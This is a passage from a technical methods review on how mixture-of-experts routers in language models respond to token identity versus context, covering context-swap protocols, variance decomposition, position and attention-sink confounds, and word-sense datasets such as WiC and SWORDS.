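If the context swap gives nearly as much overlap as a repeated run, the choice of experts is mostly intrinsic for the contexts tested. If it gives little more overlap than the random pairs, hardly any experts stay the same across contexts because of the token.

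The experiment by Hayashi and colleagues comes close to this design. They sorted the generated programs into groups that compiled to identical machine instructions, and compared tokens at matching places within and between groups. If programs in the same group count as the same context, the Jaccard overlaps are as follows:

| Comparison | Layer 0 | Layer 14 | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
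| Same token, same context | 0.828 | 0.618 | 0.649 |
| Same token, new context | 0.709 | 0.485 | 0.483 |
| New token, same context | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| Both new | 0.101 | 0.223 | 0.175 |

The token affected the overlap much more than the program did. On average, moving a token to a different program lowered the overlap from 0.649 to 0.483, while changing the token within the same group lowered it to 0.179, almost the level for unrelated pairs. The level for unrelated pairs more than doubled between layers 0 and 14, so each layer needs its own baseline.

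Even programs in the same group had different comments and blank lines, which probably explains why the first row is so far below 1. Programs in different groups still answered the same prompt, so a swap to an unrelated text might lower the overlap further. Hayashi and colleagues attribute the overlap of 0.175 between unrelated pairs to the shared prompt, because this overlap is 11 times the value for evenly used experts (0.016). But experts that run for most tokens whatever the prompt would also raise the overlap. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of tokens from different prompts.

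## Placing the same token in different contexts

A context swap takes little computation. The researcher gives the model two texts that contain the same token and records which experts the model selects for that token in each. Most of the effort goes into preparing the texts, because the effect of any other difference between them can be mistaken for an effect of meaning.

### The protocol

1. Choose the token types. Include grammatical words, punctuation, names and ordinary nouns, since a result for "an" may not hold for "apple".
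2. Check that the model tokenises the word identically in every text. Many vocabularies have separate entries for "apple", "Apple" and "apple" with a space in front, each with its own embedding. A word may also be one token in one text and two in another. Comparing vocabulary numbers is safer than comparing printed words.
3. Write the contexts, or sample them from real documents. Written contexts are easier to match, while sampled ones are more natural. Use several for each topic, so that the result doesn't rest on one odd sentence.
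4. Match position and length. Every context should put the same number of tokens before the target token, and should open with the same start marker if the model uses one.
5. Record the router scores of all experts at the target's position, in every layer, along with the experts that the router picked. A list of experts alone would not allow anyone to work out the margins later.
6. Compare the records layer by layer, with an overlap measure and the baselines from repeated runs and random pairs.

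With sampled contexts, the swap compares the same token types across different kinds of document. Zhou and colleagues did this for the neurons inside experts and found that most of the difference between domains remained with token types held fixed.

The context must come before the target, because attention in a decoder-only model does not reach later text, as the layer equations in *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) show. "The apple fell from the tree" and "The apple logo lit up" therefore give "apple" exactly the same hidden state in every layer. A researcher who put the clue after the word would find perfect overlap and might wrongly conclude that the routing is intrinsic. "She opened the laptop with the apple" puts the clue where it can act. (In an encoder, such as the half of ST-MoE that reads the input, attention covers the later text too, so a clue works on either side.)

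Placing the contextual clue after the target token is a good test of the experimenter's code. If changing only the text after the target changes the target's experts more than repeating the run does, something is wrong. For instance, the program may be reading the scores one position too late.

### Crossing every token with every context

A single swap shows whether one token's experts changed between two contexts. To measure how much the token and the context each contribute to the scores, a researcher can put every token in every context. Twenty tokens and twenty contexts make 400 texts, which give a table of 400 scores for each expert in each layer.

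Two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits such a table into parts. For token *t* in context *c*, an expert's score is

s(t, c) = μ + τ(t) + κ(c) + δ(t, c)

Here μ is the mean of the whole table. The token effect τ(t) is the token's mean minus μ, and the context effect κ(c) is the context's mean minus μ. The remainder, δ(t, c), is the interaction, or what the particular combination adds beyond the two separate effects. No published study appears to have applied this split to router scores with tokens and contexts as the two factors.

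Suppose that one expert gets these scores:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Token B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The overall mean is 1. Token A adds 1 and token B subtracts 1, while context 1 adds 1 and context 2 subtracts 1. Adding these effects to the mean reproduces every cell. For example, token A in context 1 gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and token B in context 2 gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is therefore zero, and the scores are additive. The squared distances from the overall mean add up to 8. Token and context each account for 4, or half of the variance.

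Now suppose the expert needs a score above 2 to be among the top *k*. Only token A in context 1 scores that high, so the table of selections has a 1 in that cell and 0 in the other three. The same analysis now attributes a third of the variance to the token, a third to the context and a third to their interaction. The cut-off created this interaction, which is absent from the scores.

Moving from context 1 to context 2 lowers both tokens' scores by 2, but only token A loses the expert. An experimenter who tested only token B would find the same selection in both contexts and could miss the equally large effect of context. Analysing the scores as well as the selections avoids this. In a real layer the threshold also changes, because it depends on how the other experts score for the same token and context.

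Real scores are unlikely to be perfectly additive. Attention weights depend partly on the target token, so the same preceding text contributes differently to "apple" than to "river". The rescaling step also depends on token and context together, and from the second layer on, the nonlinear experts mix the two further. Before the analysis, the researcher should subtract each cell's mean score over all experts, as when comparing raw scores. Summing the squared effects over the experts then gives shares for the whole layer.

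The variance shares depend on the size of the table and on the words and texts in it. If the scores were pure noise, the token, the context and their interaction would each account for a third of the variance, on average, in a table of two tokens and two contexts. In a twenty-by-twenty table, the token and the context would account for about 5% each and the interaction for 90%. The token's share would be small for twenty near-synonyms in legal, medical and culinary texts, and large for twenty unrelated words in similar sentences.

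Full crossing is also difficult in practice because not every word fits every text. After "She peeled the", for example, "apple" fits but "although" does not. Choosing tokens from one grammatical class helps. Another option is to end every context with a phrase that any word can follow, such as "The next word is", but then all contexts share their last few words and the experiment may understate the influence of context.

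*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) has the closest published design, but it crosses experts with other experts. It takes one expert that the router selected and the best expert that the router didn't select. Each is paired with the experts that the router ranked above the selected one, and also with alternative sets of experts. The interaction is the difference between two differences, which is (3 − 1) − (1 − (−1)) = 0 for the scores above and (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1 for the selections.

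### "Apple" and a six-token sentence in gpt-oss-20b

Wang and colleagues performed the swap in its simplest form on gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts in each layer. They put "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context and plotted which experts ran in each. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. They then put a six-token sentence in an everyday context and in a medical context and plotted how often each expert ran over the six tokens. Again, they found that routing in deep layers depended on the context.

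This is expected if the embedding dominates the hidden state in early layers and context accumulates with depth. It also contradicts the strongest version of the claim in *OpenMoE*, that the router sends a token to the same experts whatever the context, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

The swaps reveal little about how large or general the effect is. Wang and colleagues plot the results but don't report overlap values. With four experts per token, the overlap for "apple" in any layer can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and two random selections would share half an expert on average. One word in two contexts is too little data for a reliable curve over the layers. In coding text, "apple" may also suggest the company rather than the fruit, in which case the swap changed the word's meaning as well as the topic.

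The six-token sentence gives more data, but pooling its tokens hides which token went to which expert. If two tokens exchanged experts between the contexts, the pooled frequencies would stay the same. Earlier tokens in the sentence also serve as context for later ones. The five tokens just before the sixth are the same in both texts, so its context changes less than the first token's.

This result is slightly at odds with another finding from gpt-oss-20b, that the model used nearly the same experts in deep layers when reading an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. One reason for that overlap may be the chat template, the fixed markers and headings that wrap a user's message. Wang and colleagues found that the overlap weakened when they removed the template. A swap inside the chat format could therefore show more overlap in deep layers than the same swap in plain text, so both texts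 in a swap need the same format.

### Programs that share a prompt

The experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, whose averages appeared earlier as an example of baselines, is the best source of numbers by layer. They prompted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for a C function that sorts a million integers, about 80% of them already in order. Whenever the next token was uncertain, they continued the program with each of several candidates, producing a tree of programs. Of the 851 completed programs, 691 compiled, and these fell into 189 groups, each containing programs with identical machine instructions.

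A text-matching tool then aligned the token sequences. The table shows the Jaccard overlap for tokens in programs from the same group ("equivalent") and from different groups ("other"). The last column corrects the same-token overlap between different groups as in the previous section, using the overlap of different tokens as the baseline.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent | Same token, other | Different token, other | Corrected score, other |
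|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.103 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.190 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.194 | 0.30 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.30 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.156 | 0.39 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 | 0.32 |

Similarity for the same token is 0.828 in the first layer and falls to about 0.6 in the middle layers, while similarity for different tokens rises from 0.101 to a peak of 0.223. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the token dominates routing in the input layers. They find that context has its greatest influence in the middle layers, where it makes routing less similar across occurrences of one token and more similar across different tokens.

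Between equivalent programs, more than half of the fall in similarity from layer 0 to layer 26 occurs by layer 4, so the early part of this pattern is clear. The recovery in deep layers is less certain. Same-token similarity rises at layer 34, but in non-equivalent programs it reaches its lowest listed value, 0.401, at layer 38. The figures fit a steep early fall followed by an uneven plateau about as well as they fit a dip in the middle.

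The corrected score drops from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.30 in layers 20 and 26, then rises to 0.39 in layer 34. Its lowest value is still about 45% of the layer 0 value, so the token matters at every depth listed.

Hayashi and colleagues also followed 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a branching point. Similarity for the same token was 0.578 right after the branch and fell to 0.294 after 200 further tokens, when the contexts differed much more. Similarity for different tokens also fell, from 0.257 to 0.086, but the corrected score still dropped from 0.43 to 0.23. This comparison is closer to a proper swap than the main one because the tokens are at the same step after the same prompt, which keeps position equal. The later figures rest on few tokens, because the two programs had the same token at 20% of steps just after the branch but only 2% later on. The kinds of token that still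 matched may also have changed.

Within equivalent programs, similarity varied by kind of token: 0.685 for keywords (from only 23 comparisons), 0.668 for punctuation, 0.653 for variable and function names, 0.594 for whitespace and 0.522 for numbers. Hayashi and colleagues describe numbers as the least dependent on context, because different tokens at numeric positions shared few experts. By the same-token measure, however, numbers look the most dependent on context, because they kept fewer of their experts from one program to another than any other kind of token did.

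Of the model's 40 layers, 30 use linear attention, which takes less compute, and 10 use full attention. The similarities did not differ significantly between the two types, so a layer's depth seems to matter more than the type of attention just before the router.

The main comparison departs from the protocol in two ways: the model wrote the contexts itself instead of having them assigned to tokens, and the matching lined up tokens by content, not position. Two programs were identical except that one had 3 lines of comments and the other had 112, which would put matching tokens after the comments at very different positions. The matching also covered only about 26% of the tokens. The shared prompt also limits the comparison. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* that continuations of one prefix share nearly all the preceding text, so part of their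 agreement in routing is built in.

Hayashi and colleagues suggest that *OpenMoE* missed the influence of context because it displayed only one layer. But that layer was in the second half of the model, where their own figures show that context has an influence.

### Fixed tokens in reasoning runs

Chen and colleagues compared routing at an anchor, a token that the model produces in every answer. They ran each problem 64 times and used weighted Jaccard to compare the experts at the anchor across runs. For a Qwen model on ten problems from a mathematics competition, the anchor was the token that ends its message. Fewer than 5% of a run's nearest neighbours in routing came from a different problem, compared with about 90% expected by chance. For gpt-oss, the anchor was the marker that opens the final response, and the routing separated runs at low, medium and high reasoning effort with less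 than 1% mixing.

They conclude that the same token does not imply the same routing. However, a context swap has to fix the router's input token, and this experiment fixed the output token instead. They recorded the experts while the model was predicting the anchor, when the router was processing the token before it. If one answer ends in "12" and another in a full stop, the router processes "12" in the first run and the full stop in the second, even though both runs then produce the same end marker. Some of the separation between problems may therefore come from differences in the input token rather than in the context.

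This objection applies less to the gpt-oss marker, which is three tokens long. The model reads the first two tokens to predict the second and third, and all three are the same in every run. But the effort setting is part of the prompt, so the model can read it directly. Higher effort also normally means longer reasoning, which moves the marker further from the start, and Chen and colleagues did not match positions.

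Recording the experts used at the next step, when the model processes the anchor as input, would make this a same-token comparison. This works for words such as "so" and "now", which Chen and colleagues also used as anchors. The model stops before processing the token that ends the message, so for that token the researcher would have to feed the finished text back in.

Nearest neighbours can separate the problems even when expert overlap is high. If context changed just a few of a token's experts, but did so consistently, the separation could be almost perfect. The result is good evidence that routing carries traces of the context, but it doesn't measure how many experts the context changed.

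### Position

If two contexts differ in length, the target token sits at a different position in each, and that alone might change the routing. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, tested whether information about position reaches the router. They cut OLMoE off just before its first router, fed it 256-token texts and trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from the vector the router receives.

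| Task | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the text | 91.7% | 50% |
| Which quarter | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which sixteenth | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Odd or even position | 49.9% | 50% |

The vector contains only rough information about position. Bershatsky and Oseledets attribute this to the slowly varying components of rotary position encoding, which attention in OLMoE uses to account for the distance between tokens. The number of tokens that attention averages over may also contribute, since it grows through the text.

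Bershatsky and Oseledets conclude that routers use position, but their classifier shows only that the information is available. A router has its own fixed rows of weights and may not use it. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) separates the part of the hidden state that can affect the router's scores from the part that cannot, and the classifier could have relied on either. Bershatsky and Oseledets also counted how often each expert ran at each position. In OLMoE, the rates fluctuated around a steady average, which suggests that position has little effect on the overall use of experts. The effect on a particular token could still be larger.

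Matching the target token's position exactly removes the effect of position from a swap. Measuring that effect is harder. Rotary encoding depends on the distance between tokens, so adding 100 to every position number changes nothing. The only way to move a token further from the start is to put more text in front of it, which also changes its context. A reasonable approach is to keep the last 50 tokens before the target fixed, put filler of different lengths in front of them, and average over many fillers. If the selected experts change with the length of the filler but hardly at all with its content, position is the likely cause.

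### The first token of a text

The first position is a special case because many attention heads give much of their weight to the first token, whatever it means, a pattern called an attention sink. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the sink to a few "super experts", which respond strongly to sink tokens and write extremely large values into the hidden state. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these among its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two and Mixtral has one. In each model, the super experts were the same on web text, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, mathematics problems and code.

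The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens consistently get high router scores for the super experts, while other tokens have more even scores. A word moved from the first position to a later one may therefore no longer be routed to a super expert, even if its meaning stays the same. Wang and colleagues compared hidden states and router scores and also found that first tokens were outliers in five models.

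The same effect may explain a finding in *What Gets Activated* (2026) that the tokens activating "driver" experts, meaning experts with a strong causal effect on the model's output, came disproportionately from the start of the input. The study suggests a bias from left-to-right processing or the importance of introductory text, but a sink would be a simpler explanation for at least the first token.

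Where the sink forms depends on training. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model that always saw a special start marker in training relies on that marker for its sink, which disappears if the marker is missing. A model trained without one forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. A swap should therefore keep the start marker that the model had in training. If one of the two texts lacks it, attention may differ throughout that text. The target should never be the first token, because the sink may form there and because a decoder-only model would have no earlier text to swap.

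### Artificial text

The contexts researchers construct can be unlike anything the model saw in training. To see how routers respond to such text, Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text. The router's confidence, meaning the average softmax probability of its highest-scoring expert, was lower than on the original passages. They explain that the router's rows fit the directions in which hidden states vary on ordinary text, and that hidden states from scrambled text fit them less well.

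In a context swap, strange text can therefore change which experts the router selects simply because it is strange. More even router scores probably also leave smaller gaps at the top-k cut-off, so small disturbances replace more experts. Comparing a natural context with a list of random words would then overstate how much the router responds to meaning.

Repetition distorts the result in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues repeated their input texts up to 12 times, unrelated texts used increasingly similar experts. Repeating a sentence to make a short context as long as its partner could therefore hide a real effect of context.

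Sampling contexts from real documents avoids most of this. If the researcher has to write them, it helps to record the router's confidence and the model's perplexity on each text and compare only texts with similar values. The researcher can also test a shuffled copy of each context. If the router sends the target token to the same experts after both versions, the words themselves probably matter more than their order. If the experts differ, the cause could be either the lost word order or the strangeness of the shuffled text.

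Full crossing raises the same problem even when all the contexts are natural, because some combinations will be odd. For example, "apple" is an odd word to put in place of "scalpel" in "The surgeon reached for the scalpel." An interaction between token and context may then reflect surprise as much as meaning. Researchers can measure that surprise using the model's probability for the target token given the preceding text, then repeat the analysis with only the tokens and contexts whose combinations are reasonably likely under the model.

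## Ambiguous words as test cases

An ambiguous word makes a more demanding context swap than an ordinary one, because the new context changes what the word means. "Bank" can be the side of a river or a business that lends money. Both senses have the same spelling and embedding, so only the context can lead the router to treat them differently. A router that responds only to token identity would give both senses the same experts. One that responds to meaning would tend to send river banks to one set of experts and lenders to another. (Punctuation can be ambiguous too, and *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* compares three uses of the colon.)

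If a model routes an ambiguous word to different experts when its sense changes, that is evidence of contextual specialisation. Several studies go further and conclude that routing is semantic, or based on the word's meaning. This is harder to show because the topic and neighbouring words usually change along with the meaning.

### WiC, SCWS and SWORDS

Linguists had already labelled the senses of many words in context, so researchers could borrow existing datasets. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) contains pairs of short texts that use the same noun or verb, with each pair labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both texts. One pair is labelled "different" because "bed" means the bottom of a river in the first text and a piece of furniture in the second. Another is labelled "same" because "window" means a period of time in both.

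The texts are example sentences from three dictionaries and similar resources, mainly WordNet, a database that sorts English words into senses. A pair counts as "same" if the resource lists both sentences under one sense. WordNet draws fine distinctions, with more than 40 senses for the verb "run", so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses were closely related. People agreed with the remaining labels 80% of the time, compared with 57% for a sample of the removed pairs and 50% for guessing. As *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out, the task has no list of senses, so the examples alone determine how far apart two meanings must be to count as different.

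WiC's texts need checking before use in a context swap, because the dataset was not designed for studying routers. One item pairs "Justify the margins" with "The end justifies the means", but "Justify" and "justifies" have different embeddings. "Justify" also opens its text, so no earlier text can affect its routing. In the sentence about the river, "of the river" comes after "bed", too late to affect how a decoder-only model routes "bed".

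*Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes* (Huang, Socher and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity dataset (SCWS). The dataset contains 2,003 pairs of words, with each word in a passage from Wikipedia. Ten people rated how similar the two words in each pair were. One pair is "bank", in a sentence about the Des Moines River, and "money", in a sentence about money laundering.

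Only 8% of the pairs in SCWS contain the same word twice, so it mostly tests whether a model treats similar words alike. The ratings are also noisy. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found an average correlation of 0.52 between one rater and the mean of the others. Word vectors that ignore context reached 0.65, which makes SCWS a poor test of sensitivity to context.

*Swords* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) reverses the context swap by keeping the sentence and changing the word. It covers 68,683 possible substitutes for 1,132 words in context, and up to ten people said whether they would use each one. For "straightforward" in "My favorite thing about her is her straightforward honesty", 80% accepted "sincere" but only 10% accepted "level", although a thesaurus lists it as a synonym.

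### Switch Transformers and human judgements

Arnold and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Switch Transformers, a family of encoder-decoder models trained to fill in missing passages. The versions they used have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. The router picks one expert per token, so the routing overlap of two words in any layer is either 0 or 1. For a finer measure, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon similarity of the router's probabilities and averaged it over the layers.

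They then compared this routing similarity with the human ratings in SCWS using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the word pairs match and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this once with each word on its own and once with the word in its passage.

| Experts per layer | Encoder, word alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, word alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
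| 8 | 0.244 | 0.318 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| 32 | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.256 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.376 |
| 128 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.256 |
| Average | 0.277 | 0.379 | 0.214 | 0.230 |

In the encoder, adding context raised the correlation in all five models, and by more in the two largest. The decoder's average hardly changed, but its correlation fell by 0.148 with 32 experts and rose by 0.093 with 64 and 0.118 with 128. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the encoder responds to context more than the decoder does, and that the response grows with the number of experts. The encoder results support this fairly well. The decoder results are too erratic to support much, since the one large fall is bigger than any of the rises.

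The correlation could be higher in context even if the router does not distinguish senses. A word on its own is unusual input for these models, and that alone may make its routing less orderly. Testing each word in an unrelated passage would have been a useful comparison. If the correlation rose there too, the benefit would come from having ordinary text around the word, whatever its subject.

WiC provides a more direct test because both texts contain the same word. Routing similarity tended to be higher for same-sense pairs than for different-sense pairs, but the two distributions overlapped a good deal. For each layer, Arnold and colleagues also calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. In the encoder, it rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell slightly. They suggest that the last layers specialise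 in filling in the missing passages. Cohen's d was much lower throughout the decoder.

Words with more senses did not show a significantly larger difference in routing. This is weak evidence against routing by sense, because a WiC pair involves at most two senses, however many the word has. There is no obvious reason why the two senses of "run" in a pair should be further apart than the two senses of "bat". The sense counts also came from WordNet, which draws very fine distinctions. Arnold and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as a word's frequency, may matter more.

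### Same and different senses in larger models

Olson and colleagues applied WiC to much larger decoder-only models. The first version of their study, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025), covered the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and two Mixtral models. The revised version covers six models and adds an experiment with SWORDS. For about 1,000 WiC pairs, they counted the experts that the two occurrences of the word shared in each layer and corrected the count for chance.

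In every model, same-sense pairs shared more experts than different-sense pairs, and the difference was statistically significant. It was largest in the middle layers but still small, at no more than about 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical routing. For DeepSeek-R1, the chance overlap is 0.25 experts, so 0.06 corresponds to 0.06 × (8 − 0.25), or a little under half an expert out of eight.

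With 1,000 pairs, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The first version reports a t statistic, the difference divided by its estimated error, of 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.8 for the smaller Mixtral. If the pairs were split evenly between same-sense and different-sense, the differences are about 0.77 and 0.49 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the distributions are also bell-shaped, a random same-sense pair would share more experts than a random different-sense pair about 71% of the time in DeepSeek-R1 and 64% in the smaller Mixtral. Same-sense pairs therefore share only slightly more experts, but the difference is fairly consistent across pairs.

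Errors in the WiC labels would make the measured difference too small. People disagreed with 20% of the labels. If 20% of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured difference would be 60% of the true one, because each group would contain pairs that belong in the other.

A small difference between the groups can also occur when context has a large effect on routing. Context may change many experts in both same-sense and different-sense pairs, and subtracting one group's overlap from the other's removes that shared effect. Comparing each group with a repeated run would show this effect.

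Olson and colleagues also report in the first version that the difference grows with model size. But DeepSeek-R1 differs from Mixtral in training and number of experts as well as size. They acknowledge that having 256 experts instead of 8 could by itself produce finer specialisation. Testing this would require models that differ only in size or only in the number of experts.

### What the definition prompt measures

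Olson and colleagues measured the word where it was repeated, not in its original place. They gave the model the sentence, asked it to define the word "in this context", and began the model's reasoning with a line that repeats the word. By the time the model reaches the repeated word, it has read the whole sentence, including any clues that come after the word's original place. The repeated word also follows the same few tokens every time and has the same grammatical role.

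The disadvantage is that the model may process the repeated word differently from a word in ordinary text. Answering the prompt requires the word's meaning, so attention may gather information about meaning at that position. The experiment shows that the router responds to this information when it is present, but not that the router would treat "bed" in a novel the same way.

The fixed wording could also make the difference smaller. All the prompts share the tokens just before the repeated word, which should make the routing more alike whatever the sense. They also share the token that comes next. Since later layers of OLMoE specialise more in the token the model is about to predict, this may help explain why the difference peaks in the middle layers rather than the final ones. But Arnold and colleagues found a similar peak in the encoder without such a prompt, so the prompt is unlikely to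 be the whole explanation.

A researcher could separate these effects by recording the experts at both places, using only sentences in which the clue comes before the word. If the difference appears only at the repeated word, it probably depends on the request for a definition.

### Substituting a word in a fixed sentence

In the SWORDS experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the rest of the sentence the same and replaced the target word with a similar or a less similar one, such as "splendid" or "notable" for "glorious". The original word shared more experts with the similar substitute, which they take as further evidence of semantic routing.

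This is good evidence that experts are not tied to particular spellings, but it reveals little about whether routing depends on context. Words with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, and a linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden states. A router that did not use context could therefore send "glorious" and "splendid" to many of the same experts. That would count as intrinsic specialisation, with related token types sharing experts.

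To test for the effect of context, the researcher would need two substitutes for a word, each closer to it in meaning in a different text. "Shore" is closer to "bank" in a text about rivers, and "lender" is closer in a text about loans. If "bank" shared more experts with "shore" in the first text and more with "lender" in the second, the words' embeddings could not explain the reversal, because they are the same in both texts. Odd combinations, such as "lender" in a text about rivers, would need the same checks for surprise as in any fully crossed design.

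### The "bank" example

The earlier "bank" example, from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compares the word in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model is small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. It selects 4 of 1,024 experts, and the version with several rounds of routing does this three times in a row within each layer. The 14.3% Jaccard overlap is for each of the first two rounds, and the overlap in the third was 33.3%.

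With four experts per set, sharing one gives 1/7, or 14.3%, and sharing two gives 2/6, or 33.3%. So the two occurrences shared one expert in each of the first two rounds and two in the third. The study's headline figure of 86% different experts leaves out the third round, in which half the experts stayed the same.

If all experts were used equally, two random selections of 4 from 1,024 would share about 0.016 experts on average (4²/1,024), so even one shared expert is far more than chance would produce. The chance-corrected overlap is about 0.25 in the first two rounds and 0.50 in the third, which suggests that token identity, as well as context, affects the routing. But the shared experts mostly handle function words such as determiners and may be active for many tokens, so the true chance overlap could be considerably higher.

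The study concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic, not positional". The example shows that context changed some of the experts, but it has no same-sense pair for comparison. "Steep grassy bank" might share just as few experts with "muddy river bank". With so few experts per set, replacing one adjective could also change the result a lot. The example is best read as an illustration of contextual routing, since it provides little evidence of how often it happens.

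### Sense and topic

All of these comparisons assume that same-sense and different-sense pairs differ mainly in word sense. But a text about river banks also tends to contain "water", "mud" and "fishing", while one about lenders tends to contain "loan" and "interest". A router that responded to the topic but had no access to word senses would therefore still assign more shared experts to same-sense pairs than to different-sense pairs.

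The original WiC results suggest that the labels are related to the rest of the text. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tried a simple method that averages the vectors of all the words in each text and compares the two averages. It doesn't single out the ambiguous word, yet it reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 65.5% for the best model at the time. The general similarity of the two texts was therefore enough to achieve more than half of that model's advantage over guessing.

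Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, tested this more directly by hiding the ambiguous word. They trained BERT, an encoder model, on WiC twice, once with the full texts and once with a blank in place of the word. They then calculated

context bias = (accuracy with the word hidden − accuracy from labels alone) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy from labels alone)

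If a model scored 70% on the full texts, 66% with the word hidden and 50% from the labels alone, its context bias would be (66 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 0.8. A value of 1 means the word itself adds nothing. For WiC, BERT's context bias was close to 1.

One of their examples pairs "a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "the breed of tulip", which WiC labels as different senses. With "breed" hidden, BERT still classified the senses as different. People who saw the same blanks guessed "type" in both texts and answered "same". BERT's classification seems to have come from the contrast between entrepreneurs and tulips.

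This shows that the surrounding text contains nearly all the information needed to tell the two groups apart, so a difference in routing between them is not specific evidence of sensitivity to word senses. It doesn't prove that routers respond to topic, because Liu and colleagues trained BERT to predict the labels, and a router has had no such training.

The design of SCWS links sense to topic. To find a passage for a chosen sense, Huang and colleagues kept a sentence only if its document also contained a word related to that sense. For example, a sentence about a river bank could qualify because its document mentioned a shore.

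Another result from Arnold and colleagues also fits a topic explanation. They compared routing with two sets of ratings for isolated words, one for association and one for strict similarity of meaning. "Cup" and "drink", for example, are strongly associated but mean different things. In the encoder, routing correlated more strongly with association (0.308 on average) than with similarity (0.188). Associated words often occur in the same kinds of text, so the router seems to group words partly by topic even without context.

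### Part of speech

A word's part of speech can also change with its sense. "Watch" is a noun when it means a timepiece and usually a verb when it means to look. If routers respond to part of speech, they could send the two uses to different experts because of their grammar.

In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran 5,000 English sentences through six models, including Mixtral and OLMoE. They recorded each token's expert path (the sequence of experts it visited over the layers) and trained a small neural network to predict the token's part of speech from the path alone. Its accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE.

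These figures show that expert paths contain a lot of information about grammar, but not that the information comes from context. Always guessing the most common part of speech for each word was correct 91% of the time, more often than predictions from any of the paths. If a router sent every "the" along one path and every "of" along another, the network could learn which word each path belongs to and look up that word's part of speech. In three of the models, removing the early layers from the path reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones, as one would expect if much of the information came from token identity.

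A better test would use only words that occur as more than one part of speech, such as "watch". If the routing path predicted the part of speech better than the word alone did, context must have contributed. Antoine and colleagues report accuracy only for all tokens together, so their results don't show whether it did.

Part of speech is unlikely to explain the WiC results. According to *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), each WiC pair comes with a single part of speech for the target word, so both uses are nouns or both are verbs. SCWS pairs can mix parts of speech. One contains "bats" the animals and "bats" as a verb in a text about cricket. Researchers who write their own examples also need to check that the target word's part of speech stays the same.

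### Controls that separate sense from topic

To separate sense from topic, a researcher has to vary one while keeping the other as constant as possible. This gives four kinds of pair, for which the two explanations predict the following routing overlap:

| Pair | If routing follows sense | If routing follows topic |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense, same topic | High | High |
| Same sense, different topics | High | Low |
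| Different senses, same topic | Low | High |
| Different senses, different topics | Low | Low |

WiC mostly compares the first row with the last, where the two explanations predict the same thing. The two middle rows help tell them apart. In the row with the same sense but different topics, "bank" could mean a lender in both a crime novel and a lecture on inflation. In the row with different senses but the same topic, two reports on a flooded town could be identical except that one has "they repaired the muddy bank" and the other has "they repaired the savings bank". Routing may well follow both sense and topic, and the middle rows would then show how much each contributes.

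*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) is a ready source of different-sense pairs with similar wording. It has four sentences for each of 112 ambiguous words, two for each of two senses, and Trott and Bergen tried to match the sentences' wording. Each word gives two same-sense pairs and four different-sense pairs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention in decoder-only models, used only the nouns from this dataset because the clue to a noun's sense comes before the noun, as in "marinated lamb", while the clue to a verb's sense comes after the verb, as in "broke the promise".

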